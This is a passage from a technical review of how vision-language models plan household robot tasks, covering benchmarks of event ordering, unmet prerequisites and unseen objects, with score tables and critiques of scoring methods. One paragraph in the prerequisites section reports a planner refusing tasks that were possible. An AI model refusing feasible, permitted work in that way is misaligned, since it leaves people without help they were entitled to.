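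Comparing models across benchmarks also suggests that drawing a floor plan and steering a body are different skills. GPT-5.5 drew better plans than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.265, but in HumanCLAW a Gemini 3.1 model reached the target three times as often as GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash came second on SpaceCast-Bench but did no better than a random plan on Blueprint-Bench 2. Some of these reversals may be due to the harnesses, which differ widely.

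HumanCLAW did not include Gemini 4 Carbon or any other model that scores above 0.4 on floor plans, so a better map may improve navigation too. Andon Labs could get closer to an answer by having the models mark the camera's position and direction for each photograph, and by no longer accepting mirrored plans.

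## Temporal ordering: what happened and what must come next

A robot that knows where every mug is can still start the dishwasher before it has loaded the last one. Getting the order right takes three abilities, which many tests mix together:

- Recovering the order of observed events, such as working out from a video whether someone opened the dishwasher or shut it.
- Predicting what an action will change, such as knowing that a mug will no longer go in once the rack is back inside.
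- Putting steps not yet taken into a valid order, such as shutting the door before pressing start.

The best VLMs now do well at working out the order of past events in short sequences, and they usually put the steps of a task in a sensible order. They are much less reliable at predicting the result of an action and at judging how much of a task is already done.

### Recovering the order of observed events

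A clip of a door opening, played backwards, shows a door closing. The two clips differ only in the order of their frames. Researchers can check whether a model uses that order by reversing or shuffling the frames and asking the same question. If the model answers "opening" for both the original and the reversed clip, it didn't use the order. If shuffling doesn't change the model's score on a whole test, either the model doesn't use order or the questions don't depend on it.

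Plan-Bench's Temporal Ordering subtask has 40 questions about pictures of people cooking from recipes. The model has to put events, actions or scene states in order. Guessing would score 12.5%. The table gives the accuracy Feng and colleagues report for eight of their models.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75.0 |
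| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 67.5 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 7.5 |

Temporal ordering is largely no longer a problem for the top two models, at least on short cooking sequences, where they got 37 and 36 of the 40 questions right. Not all VLMs do this well, and Claude Opus 4.8 got only half right. Model size doesn't explain the differences, because a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro.

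A model can often put pictures of cooking steps in order by using recipes it has read. If it recognises the egg in each picture, it can infer that the egg was cracked before it was whisked. A high score on this subtask therefore doesn't prove that the model can tell the order of events from the images alone.

*ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) describes a more direct check. Its team trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3.7 million questions about tasks in progress, then compared the original and trained models on *EgoPlan-Bench* (2023), where a model is given first-person video of someone partway through a task and must identify the next step. The table shows how many points each model lost when the team changed the input.

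| Change to the input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame only | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Frames shuffled | 9.9 | 31.5 |
| No images | 21.1 | 47.8 |

Before training, the model did almost as well with the last frame alone, so it was getting very little from the earlier frames. After training, removing the earlier frames lowered its score by 12 points.

Shuffling the frames hurt performance more than removing all but the last one, probably because the questions treat the last frame as the current view, and shuffling usually puts an older frame in its place. A drop after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the order of events, since the model may only be using the last frame.

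### Predicting what an action will change

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ENACT*, compared reasoning forwards and backwards by making two kinds of puzzle from the same recordings. The recordings show a simulated robot doing 29 household activities through its own camera. The team picked 3 to 10 frames from a recording, each taken after something had changed, and described the changes between them as actions, such as the fridge becoming open or the right hand taking hold of a drill. The model always gets the first frame. Then:

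- In the forward puzzle, the actions are in order and the model has to sort the remaining images.
- In the inverse puzzle, the images are in order and the model has to sort the actions.

Several orders can be correct, so a program accepts any that fits the evidence. The table shows the percentage of neighbouring steps that models and people got right, for puzzles with 3, 6 and 10 frames.

| | Forward, 3 | Forward, 6 | Forward, 10 | Inverse, 3 | Inverse, 6 | Inverse, 10 |
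|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 64.2 | 46.9 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1 | 60.8 | 37.0 | 87.9 | 70.0 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75.8 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 82.3 | 53.4 | 30.6 |
| People | 93.6 | 93.9 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 96.3 |

The models got steadily worse as length increased, while people did equally well at every length. Nearly all the models did better on the inverse puzzle, with exceptions such as the small model Idefics3-8B. InternVL3.5-241B showed the same two patterns on 960 questions made from real videos, with a forward score of 25.7% at ten frames, so the simulated pictures don't seem to be the cause.

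Wang and colleagues conclude that models are better at describing what happened than at imagining what comes next. The forward puzzle may also be harder simply because it requires more comparisons. With ten images in order, a model has nine pairs of neighbours to compare, and it can describe each change and look for the matching action. With the images shuffled, it has to work out which ones are neighbours. Starting from the first frame, it has nine candidates for the second image, eight for the third and so on, or 45 pairs in total. With three frames, the totals are two and three. This would explain why the gap between the puzzles is small for short sequences and grows with length. The forward puzzle also supplies all the future images, so the model never has to predict one without options to choose from.

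The team's analysis of GPT-5's errors is weaker evidence about their cause than it seems. The team compared the changes in the model's sequence with the true ones, step by step. In the inverse puzzle, 41.8% of the errors were changes missing from a step and another 41.8% were changes that didn't belong there. The team takes the second kind as a sign that models rely on expectations from text. But the model can only rearrange a fixed set of actions, so any change missing from one step must appear at another. The two shares must therefore be equal, and they show little more than that the order was wrong.

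*ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Northwestern University, uses questions that each involve one action by a real robot, so the model has nothing to sort. In one task, the model sees the scene before and after the action and picks the action from four options. In the other, it sees the scene before, reads the action, and picks the resulting picture from four. The 34 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored on average 4.31 percentage points higher at picking the action than at picking the picture.

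Scores differ greatly between types of action, which the average doesn't show. The questions describe actions in three ways, and the table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score for each across the robot datasets. Guessing would score 25%.

| How the question describes the action | Predicting the result (%) | Inferring the action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday instruction, such as "Close the microwave" | 65.7 | 75.1 |
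| Directions of movement in words | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| A motor command of seven numbers | 50.4 | 72.6 |

Most of Gemini's advantage at inferring actions comes from the motor commands, and that result is suspect. Claude Opus 4 picked the right command, a set of seven numbers, more than 70% of the time, but did little better than guessing when the options described the movement in words. A model that can't tell which way the gripper moved is unlikely to have worked out its exact motion from two pictures. A model may be able to find the right command by comparing the options, because the wrong ones are copies of it with a sign flipped or the numbers shifted along.

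Everyday instructions matter more for a planner, and on these the models do seem better at inferring actions than at predicting their results. When six models saw the scene from the robot's own camera, they correctly inferred 80.3% of the actions and predicted 55.4% of the results.

A model can infer an action by comparing two pictures and describing the difference, which is close to captioning, a task VLMs practise a lot in training. To predict a result, it must work out what the scene will look like and then tell four similar pictures apart. Bao and colleagues suggest this takes more precise geometric reasoning. They also found that extra camera views tended to help models infer actions but often made their predictions worse.

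A planner has to predict what an action will do, which is harder than describing what has already happened. Before adding "push in the rack" to a plan, it must predict how that will affect the remaining mugs, without an image of the result. A model that describes a finished video well may therefore be a worse planner than we would expect from its description.

### One task, 168 correct orders

The third ability concerns steps that nobody has carried out. Suppose the dishwasher has a sliding rack and needs detergent. If loading each mug counts as one step, the task has ten steps: open the door, pull out the rack, load four mugs, push in the rack, shut the door, press start, and add detergent while the door is open.

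Ten steps can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. To count the valid ones, leave out the detergent first. The other nine steps have to follow the order

open → pull out → four mugs → push in → shut → start,

and only the mugs can change places, which gives 4! = 24 orders. The detergent can then go into any of seven gaps: after the door opens, after the rack comes out, after any of the four mugs, or after the rack goes back in. The total is

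24 × 7 = 168.

A random order would have a 1 in 21,600 chance of being valid, but a test that accepts only one reference order would reject 167 other correct plans.

Giving partial credit for similarity to the reference doesn't solve this. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and a plan could be scored by the share of pairs it puts in the same order as the reference. Twelve of the pairs can go in either order, six between mugs and six between the detergent and the steps from pulling out the rack to pushing it in. A correct plan could reverse all twelve and score 33 out of 45, or 73%. A plan that presses start just before shutting the door reverses only one pair and scores 98%, but the machine won't run. A fair score would check only the 33 pairs whose order matters.

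In mathematics, a set of rules about which steps must come before others is called a partial order, and a full sequence that obeys all the rules is called a linear extension. *ACE-Brain-0.7* defines a plan in these terms. Test designers often approximate the idea. For example, the marking notes in Plan-Bench list swaps that the judge should accept.

Models do quite well when a question states the rules for ordering actions. Each of the 50 questions in Plan-Bench's Constraint Sequencing subtask gives a set of actions and rules about their order. Qwen3.8-Max answered 92% correctly, Qwen3.8-27B 82%, and Kimi-K3 and Gemma-4-31B 68% each.

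Vision-language models can also supply much of the order themselves. On RoboBench, a test of planning for robots, the ACE-Brain team had models break a task into steps. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.5. When the team removed the images, their own trained model lost only 1.5 points on these questions, so it was taking the order almost entirely from the instruction and its general knowledge. The language-prior view is right about where such plans come from. For ordinary tasks, though, the usual order is mostly valid, and relying on it does more harm by leaving out steps than by putting them in the wrong order.

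### Choosing the next step partway through a task

A robot rarely starts a task from the beginning. When it arrives in the kitchen, two mugs may already be in the rack, and a correct ten-step plan is useful only if the planner knows which steps are done.

*EgoPlan-Bench2* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,321 questions about first-person videos of people at work and at home. The model gets a goal and a video of up to five minutes showing the task so far, then picks the next action from four options. The wrong options are other actions from the same task, so a model can't rule them out as irrelevant. The team dropped questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone, and chose the final frame so that InternVL-1.5, a VLM, could not name the next action from that frame alone.

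In 2024, most of the 21 models did about as well as guessing. GPT-4V scored highest, at 32.6%. It received eight frames per video, or about one every 40 seconds in a five-minute video. In one case, the frames missed someone briefly pressing a machine's switch, and GPT-4V chose a step that was already finished. In another, it recognised the actions correctly but mistook earlier images for the present. The history helped GPT-4V most as a short, ordered list of actions rather than descriptions of the scene.

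The table puts that result beside scores published in 2026 in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*.

| Model | EgoPlan-Bench2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Seed2.1 Pro | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.8 |
| GPT-4V (2024) | 32.6 |
| Guessing | 25.0 |

GPT-6 Astra is only 5.5 points ahead of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Astra scores 75.9% on the original *EgoPlan-Bench*. The older benchmark covers only kitchens, while the newer one includes laboratories, forges and repair shops. The small loss for the untrained Qwen model suggests that the older questions may also be easier to answer from the current view alone. Differences in frames and prompts between the two evaluations could also account for some of the gap.

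Another possible reason is that some questions have more than one right answer. The steps that a robot may take next are those not yet done whose required earlier steps are all done:

F = {g : g is not done, and every step that must precede g is done}.

With the rack out and two mugs loaded, F contains loading either of the other two mugs and adding the detergent. The benchmark accepts only what the person in the video did next. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by picking options with different meanings and keeping only questions that human checkers answered the same way as the recording. But "load a mug" and "add detergent" have different meanings, so both could still appear as options, and a checker could pick the recorded one by luck.

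RoboBench shows the weakness more clearly because it tests models on both the whole plan and the next step in the same recordings. The three columns show scores out of 100 from the version of the test that the ACE-Brain team ran.

| Question | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | ACE-Brain-0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the steps? | 77.8 | 74.5 | 67.7 |
| What is the next step? | 39.0 | 34.7 | 52.1 |

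The two large models write better plans than the small specialised one but are worse at working out where they are in a plan. Even when the team gave Qwen3.5-9B the correct steps as a numbered list and asked for the number of the next one, it was right only 18.4% of the time. Always giving the most common number would have scored 33.4%. After training on tasks in progress, the model reached 51.8%. Since the list already supplied the order, the model's original trouble was in reading the state of the task from the images, as the perception and state-tracking views would predict.

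The team also asked the same question, with the same options, at two moments in one recording, chosen so that the right answer changed. Over 114 pairs, Qwen3.5-9B got 47% of the first questions and 42% of the second right, but it got both right in only 16% of pairs. If the two answers had been independent, it would have got both right in about 20%. It often gave the same answer at both moments, even though the task had progressed. The trained model got both right in 54% of pairs.

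Stronger models make a different mistake. When GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and ACE-Brain-0.7 chose wrongly on *EgoPlan-Bench*, they picked one of the three steps just after the correct one 11 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. *ACE-Brain-0.7* describes these errors as running ahead of the task. At the dishwasher, that would mean pushing in the rack while a mug is still on the counter.

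Some of these answers may be valid. If the person in the video loaded mug C and added the detergent two steps later, a model that answered "add detergent" would count as running ahead, even though that step was already allowed. Steps that come earlier in a recording are finished and rarely valid choices, so the scoring would produce a lean towards later steps even in a model that tracked the task perfectly. Marking every step in F as correct would show how much of the lean comes from the model's mistakes.

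## Ignored prerequisites: plans that read well and cannot be carried out

A planner can put its steps in a sensible order and still leave out one that the others depend on. If a plan for the mug task begins "pick up mug A, put it in the rack", most readers will assume that someone opens the dishwasher first. A robot that follows the plan literally will push the mug against a closed door.

### Three ways to neglect a prerequisite

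The same faulty plan can have three different causes. Researchers can't tell which from the plan alone, so they have to ask the model further questions.

| Fault | What happens with the dishwasher | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the prerequisite | It has no rule that the door must be open | Ask, without a picture, what must be true before a mug can go in the rack |
| The model knows the prerequisite but doesn't check it in the scene | It assumes that the door is open, or misreads the picture | Show the picture and ask whether the door is open |
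| The model checks the prerequisite but leaves out the step that would satisfy it | It reports a shut door and never opens it | Compare its answers with its plan |

The remedy depends on the fault. If the model hasn't learned the rule, it has to learn it. If it plans as though the door is open without checking, it has to check the door first. If it has already reported that the door is shut, another check won't help, and the system needs a step that compares the plan with the report.

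The perception view explains why a model misreads a door. The language-prior view explains why a model assumes the door is open, and why it might continue with the usual routine even after reporting that the door is shut.

### The step where a mug plan breaks

Take a nine-step plan: pick up each of the four mugs and put it in the rack, then start the machine. Assume that the rack has room, although no frame of the video shows this. The initial state is

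s₀ = {door shut, gripper empty, A, B, C and D on the counter, room in the rack}.

Step 1, picking up A, requires A on the counter and an empty gripper. Both facts are in s₀, so the robot can do it. The action removes those two facts and adds "A in the gripper":

s₁ = {door shut, A in the gripper, B, C and D on the counter, room in the rack}.

Step 2, putting A in the rack, has the prerequisites

pre(a₂) = {A in the gripper, door open, room in the rack}.

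Subtracting the facts that hold leaves the unmet ones:

pre(a₂) − s₁ = {door open}.

The plan therefore fails at step 2. Inserting "open the dishwasher" there doesn't fix it, because the gripper is already holding a mug and none of the task's five actions lets the robot put the mug back on the counter. The robot has to open the dishwasher before step 1, even though step 1 succeeded without it.

With that step added at the front, the robot can load all four mugs. The plan then fails at step 10 because it never has the robot shut the door, and the machine won't start with its door open. The original plan had the same omission, but it failed before reaching step 10. An error analysis that records only the first broken prerequisite will undercount such omissions.

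### Causal-Plan-Bench

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (June 2026, later revised) introduces Causal-Plan-Bench, a large test of this kind of knowledge. Its 1,200 questions, most of them about first-person videos, cover four dimensions, with three tasks per dimension and 100 questions per task.

| Dimension | What the questions ask | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Where things must be and what properties they need before an action, and why it is possible now | Multiple choice |
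| Effects | Which object the action works on and how, and what changes afterwards | Multiple choice |
| Composition | What a step changes, why the goal needs it, and how it makes a later step possible | Open-ended |
| Robustness | How to repair a faulty plan, what happens if a condition fails, and how to recover | Open-ended |

In one executability question, a person is going to fill an orange mug at the sink and carry it to a frying pan. The model must choose the arrangement needed beforehand. The correct option puts the mug beside the sink, where it can go under the tap's outlet. One wrong option leaves it at the far end of the counter, and another puts it under the bend of the tap. In the third wrong option, the mug already contains liquid, which is a result of the action rather than a prerequisite. The options differ in small visual details, so a model that can correctly state what filling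 a mug requires could still choose wrongly because it misread the clip.

GPT-5.6-sol divided each video into steps, matched the steps to stretches of footage, and recorded each step's prerequisites and effects. For each step it also wrote a what-if question, a possible failure and a way to recover. It then generated two million questions with answers from these records.

Qwen3.5-397B then ranked the questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash checked the top 500 for each task. Two of the project's ten experts reviewed each of the best 200, and the team kept 100 per task. The two reviewers' first decisions matched 96% of the time.

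The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the 15 models, with the experts' own answers for comparison.

| | Overall | Executability | Effects | Composition | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 86.97 | 87.33 | 84.33 | 89.70 | 86.50 |
| Causal Planner | 45.28 | 48.00 | 45.33 | 42.60 | 45.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.04 | 46.33 | 39.67 | 42.00 | 44.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 40.67 | 36.00 | 37.13 | 38.90 |
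| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.99 | 39.67 | 36.00 | 33.73 | 38.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.23 | 38.67 | 33.00 | 28.10 | 33.13 |

The team made Causal Planner by training Qwen3-VL-8B further on a million examples from the same process. Most of its lead over GPT-6 Astra comes from the multiple-choice questions, where it averages 46.7 and GPT-6 Astra averages 43.0. On the open-ended questions, the two are less than a point apart. Training on questions of the same style may account for some of the lead.

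The experts had an advantage too, because they helped design the tasks and the marking rules. Each answered 120 questions, and the team warns that the result does not measure how well people in general would do. Still, familiarity alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

In the task closest to the faulty mug plan, the model must diagnose and repair a plan with a wrong step. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.8 on it, its lowest result on any open-ended task. It scored 46.4 on a task where it was told what had gone wrong and only had to propose a way to recover. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the scores are consistent with the model finding it harder to spot an unmet condition than to fix one.

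### Testing the language-prior explanation

The paper attributes the low scores to language priors, but its no-vision control gives reason to doubt this. The table shows the results for the three models that the team tested with and without vision.

| Model | Overall, with images | Overall, without | Multiple choice, with images | Multiple choice, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.99 | 20.07 | 37.8 | 23.7 |
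| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 19.42 | 38.3 | 22.0 |
| Causal Planner | 45.28 | 22.90 | 46.7 | 26.0 |

The models lost 17 to 22 points overall and fell to about chance on multiple choice, so they were using the images.

Language priors could still cause some of the wrong answers when a detail is hard to make out. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model's wrong answers with images match the options it prefers without them. On the current results, poor reading of the scene explains the low scores at least as well as language priors do.

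The open-ended scores also need careful interpretation. The three models still earned 14 to 22 points in composition and robustness without images, because many of these questions state the goal, the current action or a hypothetical condition.

### One model as author and judge

GPT-5.6-sol annotated the videos, wrote the questions, marked the open-ended answers and also took the test. A blind spot in the model could therefore affect both the questions and the scores.

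To check GPT-5.6-sol's marking, three experts scored 900 answers, ten from each of the 15 models on each of the six open-ended tasks. The model's marks had a rank correlation of 0.835 with the experts' averages, where 1 would mean the same order. Its marks differed from those averages by a mean of 5.6 points and were 3.0 points higher overall.

The disagreements often involved the kind of omission the benchmark is meant to detect. In some answers, the repaired plan lacked a necessary physical condition. Others proposed a recovery without checking that it had worked, or listed the right actions but left out the change that makes the later action possible. The judge also seems to miss absent prerequisites, so the open-ended scores probably overstate how well models handle them.

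The team's comparison of three model judges also included Causal Planner, which ranked first under all three and beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.2 to 13.3 points. Its improvement is therefore not just a result of how GPT-5.6-sol scores answers, even though GPT-5.6-sol also supplied rewards during the planner's training. Its tiny lead over GPT-6 Astra on the open-ended questions, however, depends on a single judge, because Astra was not among the five models in the comparison.

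### Properties, possible actions and constraints

Causal-Plan-Bench mostly covers actions that people went on to complete. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) also tests requests that can't work as stated. It divides the knowledge an action requires into properties (such as whether a jar is sealed), affordances (what one can do with an object) and constraints (such as a block that would fall if the robot moved the one beneath it).

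The models did best on properties, but even the highest average in the six-property comparison, from Llama 4 Maverick, was only 49.4%. The results for sealed containers matter most for planning, because a robot has to open a sealed container before it can put anything in. GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether an object was sealed in 91.0% of web photographs but only 43.8% of pictures from a humanoid robot. The two sets contain different objects, but the drop suggests that a planner may fail to detect a lid even if it can state that the lid has to come off first.

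For affordances, the best model named at least one of the listed actions 40.9% of the time on average, and hardly any model named all of them. One person listed at most three actions for each type of object, so some reasonable answers probably counted as wrong.

Models scored lowest on constraints. The tests used four kinds of simulated scene, with ten versions of each and three camera angles. The highest published average is 25.8%, for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several models scored close to zero.

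These scores are hard to interpret because the language model that marks the answers checks only whether each one mentions a particular obstacle, chosen for that kind of scene. If the request is to pick up the red block at the bottom of a stack, the answer has to warn that the block on top might fall. A model gets no credit for naming a different real problem, but it can get full marks by always warning of falling blocks.

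Qwen 3 scored 80% on the stability scenes from two of the three angles, far above every other model. But the version that Gundawar and colleagues list, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is text-only and can't see the scenes. The paper gives its average as 3.3%, but its individual scores average 24.9%. The same calculation gives 23.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models that can see the scenes.

The team also asked the models 53 questions about real scenes in front of the humanoid robot, and no model got more than a quarter right. The correct answer is always "no", with a reason. For example, a model asked whether the robot can write on a notepad with a marker should say no because the marker is closed. A good planner would take the cap off, but these questions test only whether a model notices an unmet prerequisite, not whether it adds the step that would satisfy it.

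Because the correct answer to every question is "no", the questions also can't detect a model that refuses too often. This error occurs in two of the 12 cases analyzed in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (2026), where the planner refused a task that was possible. In three others, it went ahead despite a physical constraint that blocked the task.

### Missing steps in failed runs

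Questions about single actions can't show how often an ignored prerequisite makes a whole task fail. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 VLMs on 1,128 tasks in four simulated settings. In EB-ALFRED, the household setting, the model chooses commands such as "find", "open" and "pick up". In EB-Manipulation, it sets the position and angle of a robot arm. When an action fails, the simulator reports the failure and the model plans again.

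Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in EB-ALFRED, completing 64.0% of the tasks. No model completed more than 28.9% in EB-Manipulation, where GPT-4o led.

The team then examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs, ten from each group of tasks in these two settings. In EB-ALFRED, they classed 55% of the errors as planning, 41% as reasoning and only 4% as perception. Missing steps made up 23% of all errors, and invalid actions another 22%. In a further 17%, the model failed to recognise a mistake in its earlier actions, and in 13% it stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete. Perception errors were more common in EB-Manipulation, at 33%. Planning errors made up 44%, mainly because of inaccurate gripper positions.

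The 4% probably understates the role of perception. The categories follow the stages of the model's written output, in which it describes the picture, reflects on what has happened, reasons about the goal and writes a plan. If the description leaves out that the fridge is shut, the plan may lack an "open the fridge" step, and a reader could easily class that as a planning error.

The results without images are stronger evidence for the team's interpretation. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of EB-ALFRED tasks with images and 58.0% without them, so better vision would probably not have helped it much there. In EB-Navigation, which uses small movements such as turning and stepping forward, removing the images cut its success rate from 57.7% to 17.4%.

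This is almost the opposite of the result on Causal-Plan-Bench, and the simulator's messages explain part of the difference. A planner that never looks at the fridge can try to put something in, learn that the action failed, and open the door. On the basic EB-ALFRED tasks, removing these messages lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8. Household routines learned from text explain much of the rest, as the language-prior view predicts.

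*Robobench* (2025) attributes 25% of planning errors to violations of physical or spatial constraints. The planner in *APIVOT* (2026) sometimes leaves out steps that make a task possible but don't relate directly to its goal. It may also plan to put an object in a space first and clear the space afterwards. *EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) found that generated videos of household tasks also often skip or half-finish steps that later ones depend on.

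### Which kind of neglect causes the failures

A missing "open" step could come from any of the three faults, so error counts alone don't identify the cause. Systems that leave prerequisites to a separate program, like the question-based method in ViPlan, rule out two of these faults. The program contains the rule that the door must be open, and it will add an "open" step if the door is described as shut.

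The failures that remain come mostly from wrong descriptions of the scene. *UniPlan* (2026) reports failures in about 16% of cases. In the largest group, 7.5% of all cases, the VLM identified the objects correctly but misread their states, so the planner lacked facts it needed. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), 4.5% of tasks in the ALFWorld household simulator failed because the system's record of the scene was incomplete or wrong. Only 1.0% failed despite a usable record. These results show that a system that accounts for every prerequisite can still fail when the model misreads the scene, but they don't measure how often an ordinary VLM forgets a prerequisite.

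*Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small VLMs after failures in EB-ALFRED. Telling a model again that its action had failed helped little. Feedback that named the condition blocking progress raised success from 22% to 28% for RoboBrain2.5-4B, from 20% to 27% for MiMo-Embodied-7B and from 20% to 24% for InternVL3-8B.

In those extra successes, the models could repair the plan once they were told which condition was unmet, so they had probably failed to identify it themselves. But more than 70% of the tasks still failed, and in some of these the models may have left out the necessary step even though the problem had been identified.

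There is more direct evidence that models sometimes ignore what they have just checked. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) gives agents tools for tasks such as perception and classifies their errors. In 47% of the errors in EB-ALFRED, the agent called a tool and then ignored its output. The tools report more than prerequisites, so not all of these errors necessarily involve an ignored prerequisite. Still, the result suggests that giving a planner a way to check the scene will help little unless something makes the planner act on what it finds.

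None of these experiments isolates the first fault, in which the model has not learned the prerequisite at all. Researchers could easily find out how common this fault is by asking the models in words what each action requires, before showing them any scene.

### What newer models have changed

Scores on Causal-Plan-Bench have risen steadily but modestly, from 32.6 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 37.0 for GPT-5.6-sol and 43.0 for GPT-6 Astra. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra is larger on the plan-repair task, from 25.4 to 39.8.

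Newer models do much better on some tests that let them act. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write programs that control a simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts and solved 22 of the 25 tasks at least once. The tasks differ from those in EB-Manipulation, where GPT-4o scored 28.9%, so the gap between the two scores doesn't by itself measure progress. An agent that sees the result of its program can also discover an unmet prerequisite when an action fails, which a model answering a question about a video cannot do.

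Scores are lower on harder tests. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), robots have to act to find things out. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 41.4% over 35 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scores 35.7%. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), Astra solved 34% of 456 tests when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The model was the same in both, so the difference comes from the harness.

Overall success rates like these don't show how many failures involve a missing step. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) suggest that the difficulty may now lie more in checking whether prerequisites have been met than in remembering them. One household task had a clear prerequisite, since the model had to be holding an object when it turned on a lamp. It completed that task in eight rounds of writing code. In HumanCLAW, it had to find a couch, walk up to it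 and sit down, which involves few prerequisites but requires repeated checks on the body's progress. It still had not succeeded after 70 rounds.

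## Objects out of sight: assuming, searching and asking

A planner can check a prerequisite in the video only if the camera recorded it. No frame of the mug video shows the inside of the dishwasher, so even a model that reads every frame perfectly can't tell whether the rack has room. Unlike a planner misled by a reflection, this one has no image of the rack to go on, so it must guess, look inside or ask.

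### What makes an assumption unsupported

Every plan depends on some guesses, because a robot that had to confirm every fact its plan relies on would never get started. Besides room in the rack, the eleven-step mug plan needs the dishwasher to have power and water, which the video doesn't show.

According to *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026), many traditional robot systems use the closed-world assumption, which counts any fact not known to be true as false. When something is hidden, the robot's behavior then depends on how the programmer worded the fact. If the fact is "rack full", an unseen rack counts as not full, and the robot loads the mugs. If the fact is "room in the rack", an unseen rack counts as having no room, and the program finds no plan.

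An assumption is unsupported if the plan needs it to be true, nothing the planner has seen or been told establishes it, and the plan includes neither a check nor an alternative in case it is false. For example, "Open the dishwasher and load mug A" relies on the unsupported assumption that the rack has room. "Open the dishwasher, look at the rack, and unload it first if it is full" may start from the same guess, but it includes a check and an alternative.

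### A belief over possible kitchens

A planner can represent what it doesn't know as a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state of the scene. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rack is full and a 20% chance that a fifth mug stands behind the cereal box. If the two are independent, there are four possible kitchens:

| Rack | Fifth mug | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Has room | No | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
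| Full | No | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Has room | Yes | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| Full | Yes | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

A planner that considers only the likeliest kitchen will be wrong 44% of the time, although each of its two guesses is probably right.

The belief also shows when a look is worthwhile. Suppose that discovering a full rack too late, with a mug already in the gripper, wastes ten minutes, and that looking first takes one minute. If the robot assumes that the rack has room, its expected loss is

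0.3 × 10 minutes = 3 minutes.

That is more than the one minute a look costs, so the robot should look. In general, if p is the probability that the assumption is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of a look, looking pays when

pL > c.

With these times, the robot should look whenever p is above 10%, assuming a look always shows whether the rack is full. If a look detects a full rack only a quarter of the time, it saves an average of 45 seconds, which is less than the minute it takes.

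The rule depends on an accurate probability estimate. If a model estimates a 5% chance that the rack is full, the expected loss from not looking is half a minute. That is less than the minute a look takes, so the robot skips it. If the true chance is 30%, skipping the look saves that minute but loses three on average.

### Planning around things that aren't there

In the 2025 study HEAL, Chakraborty and colleagues tested how planners treat missing objects. They gave language models a task and a written list of the objects in a simulated home, using 2,574 test cases with four kinds of mismatch between task and scene. They added an irrelevant, non-existent object to the task, removed a needed object from the list, replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, or changed the objects' names to synonyms.

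The table shows how often an absent object appeared in the model's goals, as a percentage of the absent objects that the team checked for. The figures are for VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators. The table leaves out the synonyms, which mainly test consistent naming.

| Model | Irrelevant object added | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 20.1 |
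| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 5.2 | 39.0 | 47.1 |

Most of these models ignored an irrelevant object but included a missing one in their plans when the task needed it. When the team removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry task, models tended to include the machine anyway but leave out the soap. Extra reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse in the last two columns, perhaps because it gave the model more opportunity to add objects the task seemed to need.

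A model can also make a mistake without naming an absent object. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. The measure in the table doesn't count this as an error because the shower exists.

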